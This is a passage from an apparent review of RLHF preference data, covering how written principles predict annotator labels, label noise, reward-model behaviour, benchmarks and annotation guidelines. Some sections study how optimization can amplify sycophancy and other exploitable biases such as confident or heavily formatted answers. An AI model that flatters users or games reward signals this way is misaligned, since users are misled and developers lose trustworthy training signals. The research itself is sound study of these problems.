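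Sharma and colleagues predicted HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels from 23 features described in words, which is the most direct comparison that uses a large amount of data. Their formula gives each feature a fitted weight, so unlike a bare list, it settles every conflict between features. On that dataset, the weighted written criteria predicted the labels nearly as well as a large reward model of the time. The lower figures from Clifford and colleagues may therefore partly reflect their small training sets of 520 to 800 pairs.

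### Preference that resists statement

Some shared preferences may be hard to capture in any list of written principles. Philosophers use the term tacit knowledge for what people know but can't fully put into words, such as what makes a story gripping. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of tacit knowledge in 42 prediction tasks from seven fields, with 2.8 million texts.

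Their data aren't chatbot preference labels. They record selections that people made in the course of ordinary life or work, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, whether programmers merged a proposed change to their code, and how many upvotes a story received on Reddit. For each task, the researchers compared three predictors:

- The first uses only checks that a program can run, such as whether the code passes its tests or how long a text is.
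- The second adds criteria stated in words, such as whether every step in a proof is justified, which a language model scores for each text.
- The third is a language model trained on the texts themselves and their outcomes, with the criteria scores available as well.

If the third predictor does better than the second, it has learned something about the shared preference that the written criteria miss. Personal taste and chance don't count toward this gap, because no model can predict them from the text. Measured by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5, the share that the criteria miss is:

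unstated share = (AUC of the text model − AUC of the criteria) / (AUC of the text model − 0.5)

For upvotes on Reddit stories, the text model reached 0.792 and the criteria reached 0.665. The unstated share is therefore 0.127/0.292, or 43%. The table shows the results by field.

| Field | Share of predictable preference that written criteria miss |
|---|---|
| Creative writing | 43% for upvotes on Reddit stories, none for experts' best-of lists |
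| Academic papers | 42% for citations, 39% for acceptance, 36% for prizes |
| Software | 8% to 28%, depending on the task |
| Mathematics | 8% to 26%, depending on the task |
| Humor | about 15% for upvotes on Reddit jokes |
| Law and journalism | at most 15% for each field as a whole |

The low unstated share for jokes surprised the researchers, who had expected humor to be among the hardest fields to describe. Across 28 of the tasks, the unstated share tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (correlation 0.46). Votes by a whole community were the hardest to describe, and selections by expert editors or juries were the easiest.

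The obvious objection is that the researchers may have missed some criteria that people could have stated. They ran four discovery methods and borrowed a technique called capture-recapture from ecology. If a biologist's latest catch contains almost no new species, few are probably left to find. Similarly, if the latest round of proposals contains few new criteria and adds little accuracy, further searching should add little too:

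value of undiscovered criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

Here G is the gain in AUC from the latest round and μ is the share of its proposals that were new. If a round adds 0.004 and 20% of its proposals are new, all future rounds together should add at most 0.001. This limit assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first. The researchers tested it by stopping seven searches early, at 30 points in total, and the later gains stayed within the limit every time. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the projected maximum was 0.668.

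This is good evidence that running the same search methods longer would not close the gap. It is weaker evidence about criteria that those methods can't find. Some criteria came from rubrics and community rules that people had written, but no specialist wrote a rubric for the study. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's rubric might contain something their search missed.

Clues unrelated to quality, such as when someone posted a joke, could also inflate the text model's score. To find such clues, the researchers shuffled the words in each text and checked which criteria still predicted the outcome. If a measure of pacing still works on shuffled words, it is probably measuring vocabulary or length. They then removed the linear effect of these suspect variables from the text model's scores. For the Reddit stories, removing 70 variables lowered the AUC from 0.792 to 0.737. The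 criteria's AUC was 0.665, so the correction would reduce the unstated share from 43% to 30%. The researchers regard the corrected scores as conservative, because a longer story can also be a better one.

Poorly worded prompts and weak judge models explain little of the gap. Improving the prompts for every criterion would add at most 0.05 to the AUC, and an ideal judge model would add at most 0.031. In 13 of 16 tasks where people had picked from a group, the text model also came closer to their choices than the criteria did. When the two favored different papers in the citation task, the text model's pick was the more cited one 4.4 times as often as the criteria's.

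Spangher and colleagues tested rival explanations for the gap and found that none accounts for it. This leaves its cause unproven, and they don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge directly. Two people who read texts with especially large gaps often noticed clear writing, a surprising turn or a novel idea, all of which are easy to name. A criterion such as novelty may be harder to apply to one text at a time than to state, since the text model has processed thousands of other texts from the same field and the judge model is given only the one it is judging.

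These percentages don't carry over to preference labels, which usually record one person's quick choice between two responses. The features that Movva and colleagues discovered provide a rough equivalent for labels. They did not account for about a third of what a reward model could predict. The study described at most 32 features per dataset and did not estimate how many more existed, so some of that third may be preferences that people could easily state.

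## What follows for models trained and tested on these labels?

When a reward model is trained on HH-RLHF, annotators' random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of labels, but a preference that many annotators share becomes part of the reward score, and later training can strengthen it. In testing, a model that followed the principles on every HH-RLHF consensus pair would match only 71.1% of the human labels there, so a model that shares the annotators' departures from the principles can score higher. That higher score is a success only if the labels, rather than the principles, are the standard, and researchers disagree about that.

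### What reward models keep and what they lose

Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on 43,835 harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, one built on Llama-3 8B and one on Mistral-7B. On the consensus pairs in the test set, these models chose against the principles 21.8% and 22.9% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the annotators.

A reward model can depart from the stated criteria less often than its training labels do, because training on many similar pairs removes much of the effect of careless errors. Suppose annotators reject replies that encourage violence, but careless clicks reverse 20% of the labels on such pairs. The other 80% are still correct, so the reward model learns to score these replies lower and gets nearly all such pairs right. Training does not remove departures that most annotators share. If most of them prefer a vague reply to a direct one even where the criteria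 favor the direct one, the reward model learns that preference as reliably as any other.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often the Llama reward model repeats a label that goes against the consensus. The model matches 75.3% of all labels in the HH-RLHF test set. If it does equally well on consensus pairs, it differs from the label on 24.7% of them. The model and the label differ when exactly one goes against the consensus, so if both do so on x% of these pairs, then 28.9 + 21.8 − 2x = 24.7, and x is 13.0.

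| Human label | Reward model | Share of consensus pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the consensus | Follows the consensus | 62.3% |
| Departs | Follows the consensus | 15.9% |
| Follows the consensus | Departs | 8.8% |
| Departs | Departs | 13.0% |

By this estimate, the reward model departed on a little under half of the pairs where the annotators did, and on some where they did not. If its departures were independent of theirs, both would depart on only 6.3% of pairs. The estimated overlap stays above 6.3% as long as the reward model matches more than 62% of the labels on consensus pairs. Some of the shared departures probably come from wrong votes by GPT-4o.

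Averaging made less difference in PKU-SafeRLHF. On consensus pairs, the two reward models disagreed with the consensus 13.6% and 13.1% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the annotators. The project's quality checks may have already removed many of the random mistakes.

The reward models also learned much of the annotators' order of priorities. On HH-RLHF, the discretion discrepancy with the annotators was 14.3% for the Llama model and 20.5% for the Mistral model, compared with an average of 50% for unrelated rankings. The most downloaded reward model for the dataset, which was also trained on other data, had a discrepancy of 28.4%.

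### What the language models preferred after training

Buyl and colleagues then used these reward models to train two language models, again Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B. Before and after training, they asked each language model to choose the better response from pairs of responses.

| Language model | Departures, HH-RLHF | Departures, PKU-SafeRLHF | Discrepancy with annotators, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
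| Llama-3 8B, before | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3 8B, after | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% |
| Mistral-7B, before | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% |
| Mistral-7B, after | 9.05% | 60.1% | 43.9% |

Training changed almost nothing. Every difference between "before" and "after" is small compared with its margin of error. The high rates for Llama on HH-RLHF can't come from the reward model, since they were there before training. (The text of the study describes both models as going against the consensus over half the time, but the table shows that this isn't true of Mistral on HH-RLHF.)

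Buyl and colleagues take the results as a sign that RLHF may not be enough to transfer human priorities from a reward model to a language model. The test doesn't show this, because it measures whether the model can correctly say which of two given responses is better, while RLHF only rewards the model for writing responses that score well. The trained Llama model might write much safer responses than before and still give the same answers when asked to compare two responses.

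The HH-RLHF results also rest on few pairs. As before, the rates leave out pairs on which a model had no clear preference. The published standard errors suggest that the trained Llama model had a clear preference on only about 55 of roughly 1,190 consensus pairs. If it was undecided equally often on conflict pairs, its ranking of 21 principles rests on about 18 conflict pairs.

A more direct test would compare, under each principle, the replies each model writes to the HH-RLHF prompts before and after training. This would show whether the reward model's departures also appear in the text that users see.

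### Random errors in the labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) studied random label errors by flipping some labels on purpose. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. Flipping 30% of the labels left the models with 79% to 93% of their original accuracy on HH-RLHF, 85% to 94% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 92% to 95% on votes from Chatbot Arena.

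Accuracy holds up because random flips, like the coin-flip labels discussed earlier, shrink a preference without reversing it. If 90% of people prefer response A, flipping 30% of the labels still leaves A with 66% of them, but the gap between the two responses' scores falls from 2.2 points to 0.66. Shen and colleagues also saw predicted probabilities move toward 50% as they flipped more labels. The probabilities moved fastest for models trained on HH-RLHF and the Arena votes. The researchers suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to begin with.

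Measuring only a reward model's accuracy can miss damage from wrong labels, which can also shrink the gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses. The size of this gap matters in the next stage, when the language model's training weighs higher scores against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels swapped. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points for a model with 86 million parameters. But the average gap fell by half when 16% of labels were wrong for that model, and when 33% were wrong for one with 2 billion parameters.

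Wu also used the reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The reward model trained on the original labels was used to judge the chosen responses. When half of the training labels were wrong, the chosen response was no better than a random one, yet the corrupted model's own score kept rising with N, which falsely suggested steady improvement.

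The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed 40% of the reward model's choices, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed 23%. Real mistakes are probably most common among close pairs, so flipping labels at random may understate their harm. But Wu's test is harsher than guessing, because it reverses every close pair, while an annotator who guesses would get about half of them right.

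Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong preference labels affect a language model trained on them. They trained a model with 770 million parameters directly on preference pairs for summaries and helpful dialogue, while a larger reward model supplied the correct labels and judged the results. When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, each increase of 10 percentage points in that share lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting version by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the starting version when 45% of the labels were wrong, but lost to it when the labels were completely random.

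These experiments suggest that random errors on the scale found in HH-RLHF weaken training without reversing it. None of them shows how many real errors are random.

### Errors that lean one way

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain why some errors survive averaging. They let an annotator's choice depend on a state s, such as exhaustion after hours of reading distressing text. The reward model then learns the average over all states in the data:

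P(A preferred to B) = average over s of σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

Suppose rested annotators choose response A over response B 70% of the time, and exhausted ones 40%. If exhausted annotators give 80% of the labels, A wins only 46% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to prefer B. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would only make the 46% estimate more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that exhaustion changes preference labels and propose ways to test this, but they have no data showing that it does. The same calculation applies to any tendency annotators share, including a preference for confident or well-formatted answers.

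Optimization can then make a shared tendency stronger. Shapira and colleagues analyze this with the standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF:

new probability of y = (old probability of y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

Here β is how hard training pushes toward high scores, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that annotators in the Skywork preference dataset chose a structured response over an unstructured one 65.5% of the time. A reward model that attributed this preference entirely to structure would score structured responses 0.64 points higher. If the starting model writes structured responses 30% of the time, the formula gives 45% at β = 1 and 91% at β = 5, well above the 65.5% rate at which annotators chose them.

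The average score doesn't always predict the direction of the change. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim half the time. Its corrections all score 1. Of the agreeing replies, 90% score 0 and 10% are so persuasive that they score 3, for an average of 0.3. At β = 0.5 agreement falls to 45%, but at β = 2 it rises to 85%, because the few very high-scoring replies dominate. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen. They also show that the change is largest when the starting model shows the two behaviors about equally often, and close to zero when it almost never shows one of them. In their experiments with different models, datasets and ways of adding bias, reward gaps that favored agreement were common and changed behavior in every setup.

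*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment with HelpSteer2's labels, which also record how strongly people prefer a response. "Systematic" noise did essentially no harm, even when it affected every label. But this noise moved a label by only one step on a seven-step scale of strength, and the training method can absorb such a shift because it learns the boundaries between the steps. The result therefore provides little evidence about the effect of annotators who consistently reward the wrong kind of response.

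For a shared error to distort training, the language model must also be able to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatic checkers in place of human labels, finds that systematic errors behave much like noise when the model can't use them to gain reward. By that reasoning, biases toward headings, confidence or agreement are especially worrying, because a model can easily produce more of all three.

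### What a high score on the labels means

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out labels it matches. On HH-RLHF's consensus pairs, a model that always followed the principles' consensus would be 71.1% accurate. A model could score higher only by matching some of the labels that go against that consensus.

If the Llama reward model's overall accuracy of 75.3% also holds on consensus pairs, it scores about four points higher there than a model that always follows the principles, even though it goes against them on more than a fifth of those pairs. A developer who chose between the two by accuracy would then pick the model that follows the principles less often.

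The same calculation for PKU-SafeRLHF gives 85.6% for the general label, 80.0% for helpfulness and 86.0% for safety. All these figures depend on the list of 21 principles and on GPT-4o's votes. If GPT-4o's errors inflate the human departure rate by as much as estimated earlier, a model that truly followed the principles would match about 76% to 82% of the HH-RLHF labels on consensus pairs.

A model that learned every habit the annotators share could score well above the 71.1%, limited only by their random errors. By the accuracy-ceiling formula given earlier, a model could match up to about 75% of labels even if people agree with each other only 63% of the time, the rate Bai and colleagues measured. The 50 participants in one of Wu's experiments matched existing HH-RLHF labels even less often, at 56.1%. A reward model can therefore predict the labels better than people do without being a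 better judge of harm.

### How newer benchmarks choose the right answer

Reward model benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 mostly address this problem by relying less on human preferences. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) object that preference labels turn subjective choices into optimization targets. Their benchmark gives the reward model four responses to each prompt, usually one right and three wrong, so random guessing scores 25%. The method for deciding which response is right varies by domain.

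| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers identify a right response |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judge accuracy separately and must agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks the constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies written rubrics, then people check every item |
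| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Researchers write questions with several right answers |

Stating a criterion for each domain makes a high score easier to interpret, but it doesn't remove human or model judgment. Two language models can make the same factual error, and someone had to write the safety rubrics. Malik and colleagues tried to keep the safety domain conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do, so its scores are probably least informative about those cases.

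When a prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are both right, but a forced-choice preference label has to rank one above the other. The benchmark's "ties" domain addresses this weakness by rewarding a model that scores every right answer above every wrong one and keeps the differences among right answers small.

Other benchmarks keep preference and correctness apart. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still uses, has two parts. One contains 16,038 preference pairs, which *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) traces to Chatbot Arena. The other has 2,555 prompts from tests with verifiable answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, with 32 responses to each prompt. A model can do well on one part and badly on the other, which a single combined accuracy would hide. But the preference part still doesn't show whether people voted for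 an answer because it was more helpful or because it looked better.

Stated criteria don't guarantee agreement. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions, labeled with the help of rubrics. In a blind check of 5% of the pairs (about 67), people agreed with each other, and with the automatic labels, about 80% of the time. That is respectable for long legal answers, though the sample is small. A reward model's accuracy above about 80% is therefore hard to interpret, because careful readers using the same rubric would dispute many of the remaining labels.

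### Three views of the right standard

When an annotator's label departs from the principles and a reward model agrees with it, the model has either learned something the principles leave out or copied a mistake. One can't tell which from the model's accuracy, and the answer depends partly on which standard one accepts.

In one view, the labels are the standard and principles are summaries of them. Anthropic's practice in 2022 came close to this, since it let crowdworkers use their own intuitions and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". Methods that reconstruct principles from labels also fit this view, because they score a list of principles by how many labels it predicts. The main argument for this view is that people recognize good answers better than they can describe them, so if the choices of thousands of careful readers conflict with a list of principles, the list may be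 incomplete.

This argument is strongest for matters of taste, such as which of two birthday messages is warmer, and weak where annotators would change their choice if they knew more. Someone who picks a response because its link looks helpful would probably change their mind on learning that the link doesn't work, so the original label doesn't reflect even that person's own standard. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a label can serve as a standard only if the annotator had a preference in the first place, which researchers can check by asking again, rewording the question or seeing whether the answer predicts what the person does.

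On the opposite view, the principles are the standard and the labels are fallible evidence about how to apply them. Buyl and colleagues hold a version of this view for consensus pairs, where they consider the better response fully determined. They don't extend it to every pair, and they cite the jurist Aharon Barak's argument that the rule of law itself needs some discretion. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) applies the view in a reward model that adds up scores for named behaviors. Its training can forbid negative weights for desirable behaviors and positive weights for undesirable ones, so that the labels determine only how much each behavior counts.

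Supporters of this view can point out that the public can read, dispute and amend a principle, but not the unstated habits of a few hundred crowdworkers. However, a person or model still has to apply the principles. *From Constitutions to Control* itself reports that sycophancy received a positive weight when a Gemma model chose between responses under Anthropic's written constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. Principles also give no single answer when they conflict or when none favors either response, as happens in about half of the pairs in HH-RLHF and a larger share in PKU-SafeRLHF.

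Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that preferences adequately represent human values. A choice between two replies records a ranking but leaves out the meaning of concepts such as kindness or dignity, which people use to explain and criticize their choices. They also argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. For example, a reader comparing a consoling reply to a grieving user with a frank one might find neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better-worded version of the consoling reply should win, yet the reader may still be unable to choose. The Bradley-Terry formula can't represent this because it gives every response a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

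Cleaner labels wouldn't solve that problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with normative standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. In practice this is closer to the second view than it first appears, because a negotiated standard is also a criterion that someone can state. The two differ mainly over what gives the standard its authority. The proposal also shares the second view's difficulty, because somebody still has to decide which of two replies a good assistant would give.

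## How can labels be made to follow stated criteria more closely?

The strongest evidence is for giving annotators detailed written rules. In an experiment on hate speech, annotators with full guidelines agreed with each other far more often than annotators with only a short definition. Asking about one criterion at a time also helps, but less. Allowing ties, repeating pairs and asking for written reasons mainly help identify labels that lack a clear basis. No list of principles settles every pair, so the annotator, whether a person or a language model, still has to make some judgments.

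### Whose standard should the annotator apply?

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive instructions, under which annotators apply one written standard even if they disagree with it, from descriptive instructions, under which they give their own view. A company training a filter to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech vary needs descriptive ones.

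Low agreement between labels and a principle is a fault only if the annotators were told to apply that principle. Under descriptive instructions, which ask annotators for their own judgment, it is a finding about what people prefer. Chatbot Arena's instructions are fully descriptive and HH-RLHF's are mostly descriptive, while PKU-SafeRLHF's written guidelines are prescriptive.

Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

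| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The last two groups answered the same question, so the difference between them came from the guidelines. Members of the group with the short definition agreed with each other no more than members of the group that gave personal views, and the two groups showed no systematic difference in which posts they disputed. People apparently rely on their own views when they are given a criterion without an explanation. The raw percentages make agreement within these two groups look higher than it was, because most labels fell into one category and chance alone would produce about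 67% agreement.

This is good evidence that guidelines make annotators more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate. The annotators also judged single posts. Comparing two responses can be harder, since both may break the same rule to different degrees.

Both kinds of instruction have drawbacks. Good guidelines require an author who knows the topic and the data, and annotators need training and time to consult them. Someone also has to choose which view to encode, and that choice can exclude minorities. Descriptive labels avoid the choice, but representing a population can take dozens or hundreds of people per item. Röttger and colleagues cite one project that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people for 15 examples.

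Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developers' judgment to new cases, provide evidence, or hold some authority to decide how a model should behave. Each role requires asking annotators a different question and checking their answers in a different way.

| Role of the annotator | A suitable question | A suitable check |
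|---|---|---|
| Extends the developers' judgment | Which response best fits company policy? | Match with the developers' own labels |
| Gives evidence about a fact | Given what you know, is this claim true? | Agreement among informed annotators |
| Gives evidence about public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Whether the sample represents the public |
| Has authority to decide | Should the system be able to produce this? | Whether the sample represents the public |

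Coyne reads InstructGPT as using annotators to extend OpenAI's judgment, and HH-RLHF as using them as a source of evidence. But one of InstructGPT's general instructions was to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without stating whose idea of harm applied. Coyne expects such wording to produce a mixture of guesses about company policy, personal views and guesses about public opinion, and suggests that this partly explains low agreement in the field. He doesn't test the claim, though the group with the short definition fits it. InstructGPT's labelers also had longer instructions and could ask questions, so they probably had less to guess.

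### Changing what the form asks

Worked cases help most when the people who write the rules revise them as hard cases come up. Before their main round of coding, Obi and colleagues explored the data together and agreed on how to handle problems. They settled later disputes by discussing them, refining the definitions or asking a third annotator. The coders were researchers with expertise in ethics, computing and human-computer interaction, so hired crowdworkers using the same definitions might agree less often.

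An education study also links clear rules with agreement. In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025), annotators checked learners' chatbot dialogues against three sets of advice on writing prompts. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.853 for task-specific advice, 0.741 for advice based on general patterns and 0.703 for advice written by GPT. The annotators judged different things in each case, so some of the gap may come from how hard the judgments were rather than how the rules were worded.

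*Separate labels.* Asking about helpfulness and safety separately raised agreement by 5 to 7 points in *Safe RLHF*. It also lets developers state how to combine the two criteria. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness labels and a "cost model" C on the safety labels, with positive costs for harmful responses. They then trained the language model to:

maximize the average of R, subject to: average of C + d ≤ 0

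The developers choose how strict the safety limit is by setting d. During training, the penalty for harm grows when the average harm score exceeds the limit and shrinks when the score falls below it. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values improved one criterion but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable penalty in GPT-4 evaluations.

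For comparison, the researchers collected one overall label for each pair of responses from the first round and trained a model in the usual way. It became more helpful, but its safety improved much less than with separate labels. The two models were also trained with different methods, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Separate labels took more work because annotators had to check each response against 14 categories of harm and then rank each pair twice.

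Forms can also let annotators mark a tie. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs of reasoning paths and could mark either of two kinds of tie. Ties made up roughly half of their labels, and all three gave the same label on 70 pairs. Chatbot responses may be tied less often. But if half the pairs in a dataset are ties and the form forces a choice, two annotators who agree about every real difference will match on only 75% of labels.

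*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offered "about the same" as the middle of a five-point scale and asked ten participants to repeat some comparisons after three days. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The percentages match 34 of 46 comparisons and 17 of 29, samples small enough that the difference could be chance. The researchers still decided to test models only on the "much better" pairs. This makes the test less noisy but removes many of the close calls where a written criterion would be most useful. Some annotators may also choose "about the same" to avoid the work of comparing.

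*Repeated pairs.* Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into a dataset from the start:

| What the dataset contains | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The same item in a later session | Answers with no preference behind them |
| The same question in different words | Preferences that depend on the wording |
| Responses in random order | Annotators who save effort by taking the first acceptable answer |
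| Several items about one criterion, with annotator data | Different readings of that criterion |

Developers could make labels follow stated criteria more closely by dropping or downweighting answers with no preference behind them, improving questions whose answers depend on the wording, and repairing tasks that people misread. Estimating the share of random labels can take little work. With 200 repeated pairs and a reversal rate of 10%, the earlier estimate that 20% of labels are random would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The estimate still wouldn't show which labels to drop, because a random choice matches the first answer half the time.

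*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item, because most projects lose this record. In the pet example, the annotator could mark the rule against invented information as the reason for their preference. Researchers could then count the labels based on that rule without needing a judge model.

Giving reasons takes time but may not be very expensive. If each reason takes two minutes, reasons for 100,000 labels would cost about $23,000 to $30,000 at the hourly wages that *Safe RLHF* reports for its crowdworkers ($7.02 to $9.09). The larger difficulty, which Hou and colleagues also note, is that people may not know why they made a choice.

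In *adjudication*, a third person settles disputed pairs, as in the study of learners' dialogues. If two annotators label every pair and disagree on 27%, each pair needs 2.27 labels on average, which costs more than twice as much as a single label. Adjudication suits prescriptive instructions, where a dispute means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, but under descriptive instructions it discards real differences of opinion.

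### Why adding principles doesn't settle every pair

Better instructions can't help an annotator when the principles conflict or when none applies. Buyl and colleagues expect longer lists of principles to leave fewer pairs undecided but create more conflicts. Removing controversial principles or making them more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs undecided.

A simple model shows how strong the trade-off can be. Suppose each of n principles covers a share q of pairs, is equally likely to favor either response, and votes independently of the others. Then:

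indifference = (1 − q)^n

consensus = 2 × [(1 − q/2)^n − (1 − q)^n]

The term (1 − q/2)^n is the chance that no principle votes for one particular response. Subtracting the chance of no votes at all leaves the chance of a consensus for the other response, and doubling that gives the chance of a consensus for either response. The remaining pairs are conflicts.

| List of principles | Indifference | Consensus | Conflict |
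|---|---|---|---|
| 21 principles, each covering 5% of pairs | 34% | 49% | 17% |
| 42 principles, each covering 5% | 12% | 46% | 43% |
| 21 narrower principles, each covering 2.5% | 59% | 36% | 5% |

The middle row adds up to 101% because of rounding. The first row happens to be close to the actual figures for HH-RLHF, although the real principles surely overlap and vary in coverage. Doubling the number of principles removes most of the indifference, but conflicts more than double and consensus falls slightly. With many narrow principles whose results are independent, consensus can't rise much above half of all pairs, however long the list is.

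Real lists can do better when their principles tend to favor the same response. Developers can also rank the principles. A rule that safety comes before helpfulness settles every conflict between the two and keeps both principles, so it reduces conflict without adding indifference. But the rule is rigid, because even a tiny gain in safety then outweighs any loss of helpfulness.

### What annotation can borrow from courts

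Buyl and colleagues' comparison of annotators with judges also suggests remedies for conflict and indifference. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished rules, which either apply or don't, from principles, which can outweigh one another. He also held that a judge's decisions should fit one coherent reading of the law as a whole. By that standard, an annotator who sides with safety in one case and helpfulness in the next should be able to explain why safety weighed more in the first, and the explanation should hold for similar cases. Hart's demand that like cases be treated alike and Raz's demand for predictability support the same requirement.

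Courts meet these demands partly by giving reasons, following precedent and allowing review. Buyl and colleagues ask for datasets with recorded reasons, human oversight, a process for updating decisions after feedback, and reports of discretion measures in the documents that accompany models and datasets. They complain that annotators currently set precedents at will and where others cannot see them. A simple remedy would be a searchable file of past decisions on response pairs, with the reasons for each. Annotators would follow an earlier decision or explain why the new pair differs, and a reviewer could overturn a decision and amend the guidelines.

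The comparison between annotators and judges has limits, some of which Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. Annotators make far more decisions than judges do, and each has smaller consequences. Legal precedent also develops slowly enough for others to correct it, whereas training spreads an annotator's choice across many conversations at once, and models may learn that choice imperfectly.

Reviewing patterns in the labels, such as which principle takes priority in a common type of conflict, would make more sense than fully reviewing every label, which would be wasteful. A single label is usually averaged with others and, unlike a court's decision, doesn't bind particular people who can appeal it.

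Comparing annotators to judges also assumes prescriptive instructions. A judge should set personal taste aside, but under descriptive instructions the researcher wants to record the annotator's personal taste. Annotators also lack a judge's standing. Coyne argues that nothing gives a lone annotator authority over a model's behavior, though a representative group might acquire some if the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions. If annotators merely extend the developer's judgment, the developer can overrule them freely, whereas a government can't properly overrule a court.

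### Deriving principles from people's reasons

Annotators' reasons can also help researchers write the principles. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, argue that a choice alone is compatible with too many principles. In one HelpSteer2 pair, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase in English. The preferred response is longer and asks what the two strange words mean. A model given only the label might propose a principle about detail, but the annotator's written reason was that the first response sounded snarky and dismissive.

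Grounded Constitutional AI produces a constitution, a list of principles for a model to follow. For half of the list, it adapts the older Inverse Constitutional AI in three ways. First, GPT-4.1-mini starts from the written reasons in HelpSteer2 instead of inferring explanations for the choices. Second, GPT-4.1 summarizes the five most central principles in each group of similar ones, whereas the older method kept one at random. Third, the program ranks the summaries by matches / (pairs covered + 9) and keeps the top five.

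The 9 in the formula penalizes principles that rarely apply. A principle that covers two pairs and matches both scores only 0.18, while one that matches 70 of 100 scores 0.64.

The other half comes from PRISM participants' general statements about how AI should behave, which have no labels attached. The program groups these statements so that clusters of opinion stay represented, and keeps five principles from the groups whose statements are most alike.

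Bell and colleagues compared the new constitution with ten principles that the older method inferred from HelpSteer2 choices alone, and showed both to 51 people. For personal use, 41 preferred the new constitution and 10 the older one. For governing AI in the United States, 40 preferred the new one and 10 the older one, with one tie. On moral grounding, 43 favored the new one and 2 the older one.

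When another 50 people each rated six principles, three from each constitution, without seeing the full lists, the advantage disappeared. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference in whether people personally agreed with the principles or wanted them to govern AI, nor on six of seven other qualities. The new principles scored slightly lower on average on every question. The published intervals for the difference exclude zero for fairness and, barely, for resistance to distortion, both in favor of the older method.

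People may have favored the new constitution because they noticed what the older list lacked, which is a simpler explanation than Bell and colleagues' conclusion that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. Nearly all of the older list's ten principles are about clarity, detail and style, and several repeat each other, so each looks fine alone. The new list adds impartiality and a ban on false or harmful information. All 70 written explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favored the new constitution.

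The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the new method also had PRISM's value statements. Of those statements, 10.7% mentioned safety and 11.5% mentioned fairness, compared with 2.5% and 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons. A fairer test would add the same PRISM principles to both lists. The survey also measured approval, and people may approve of a principle that doesn't describe how anyone chose. Bell and colleagues treat the list as candidate principles for the people affected to discuss and ratify.

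### Having models apply written rules

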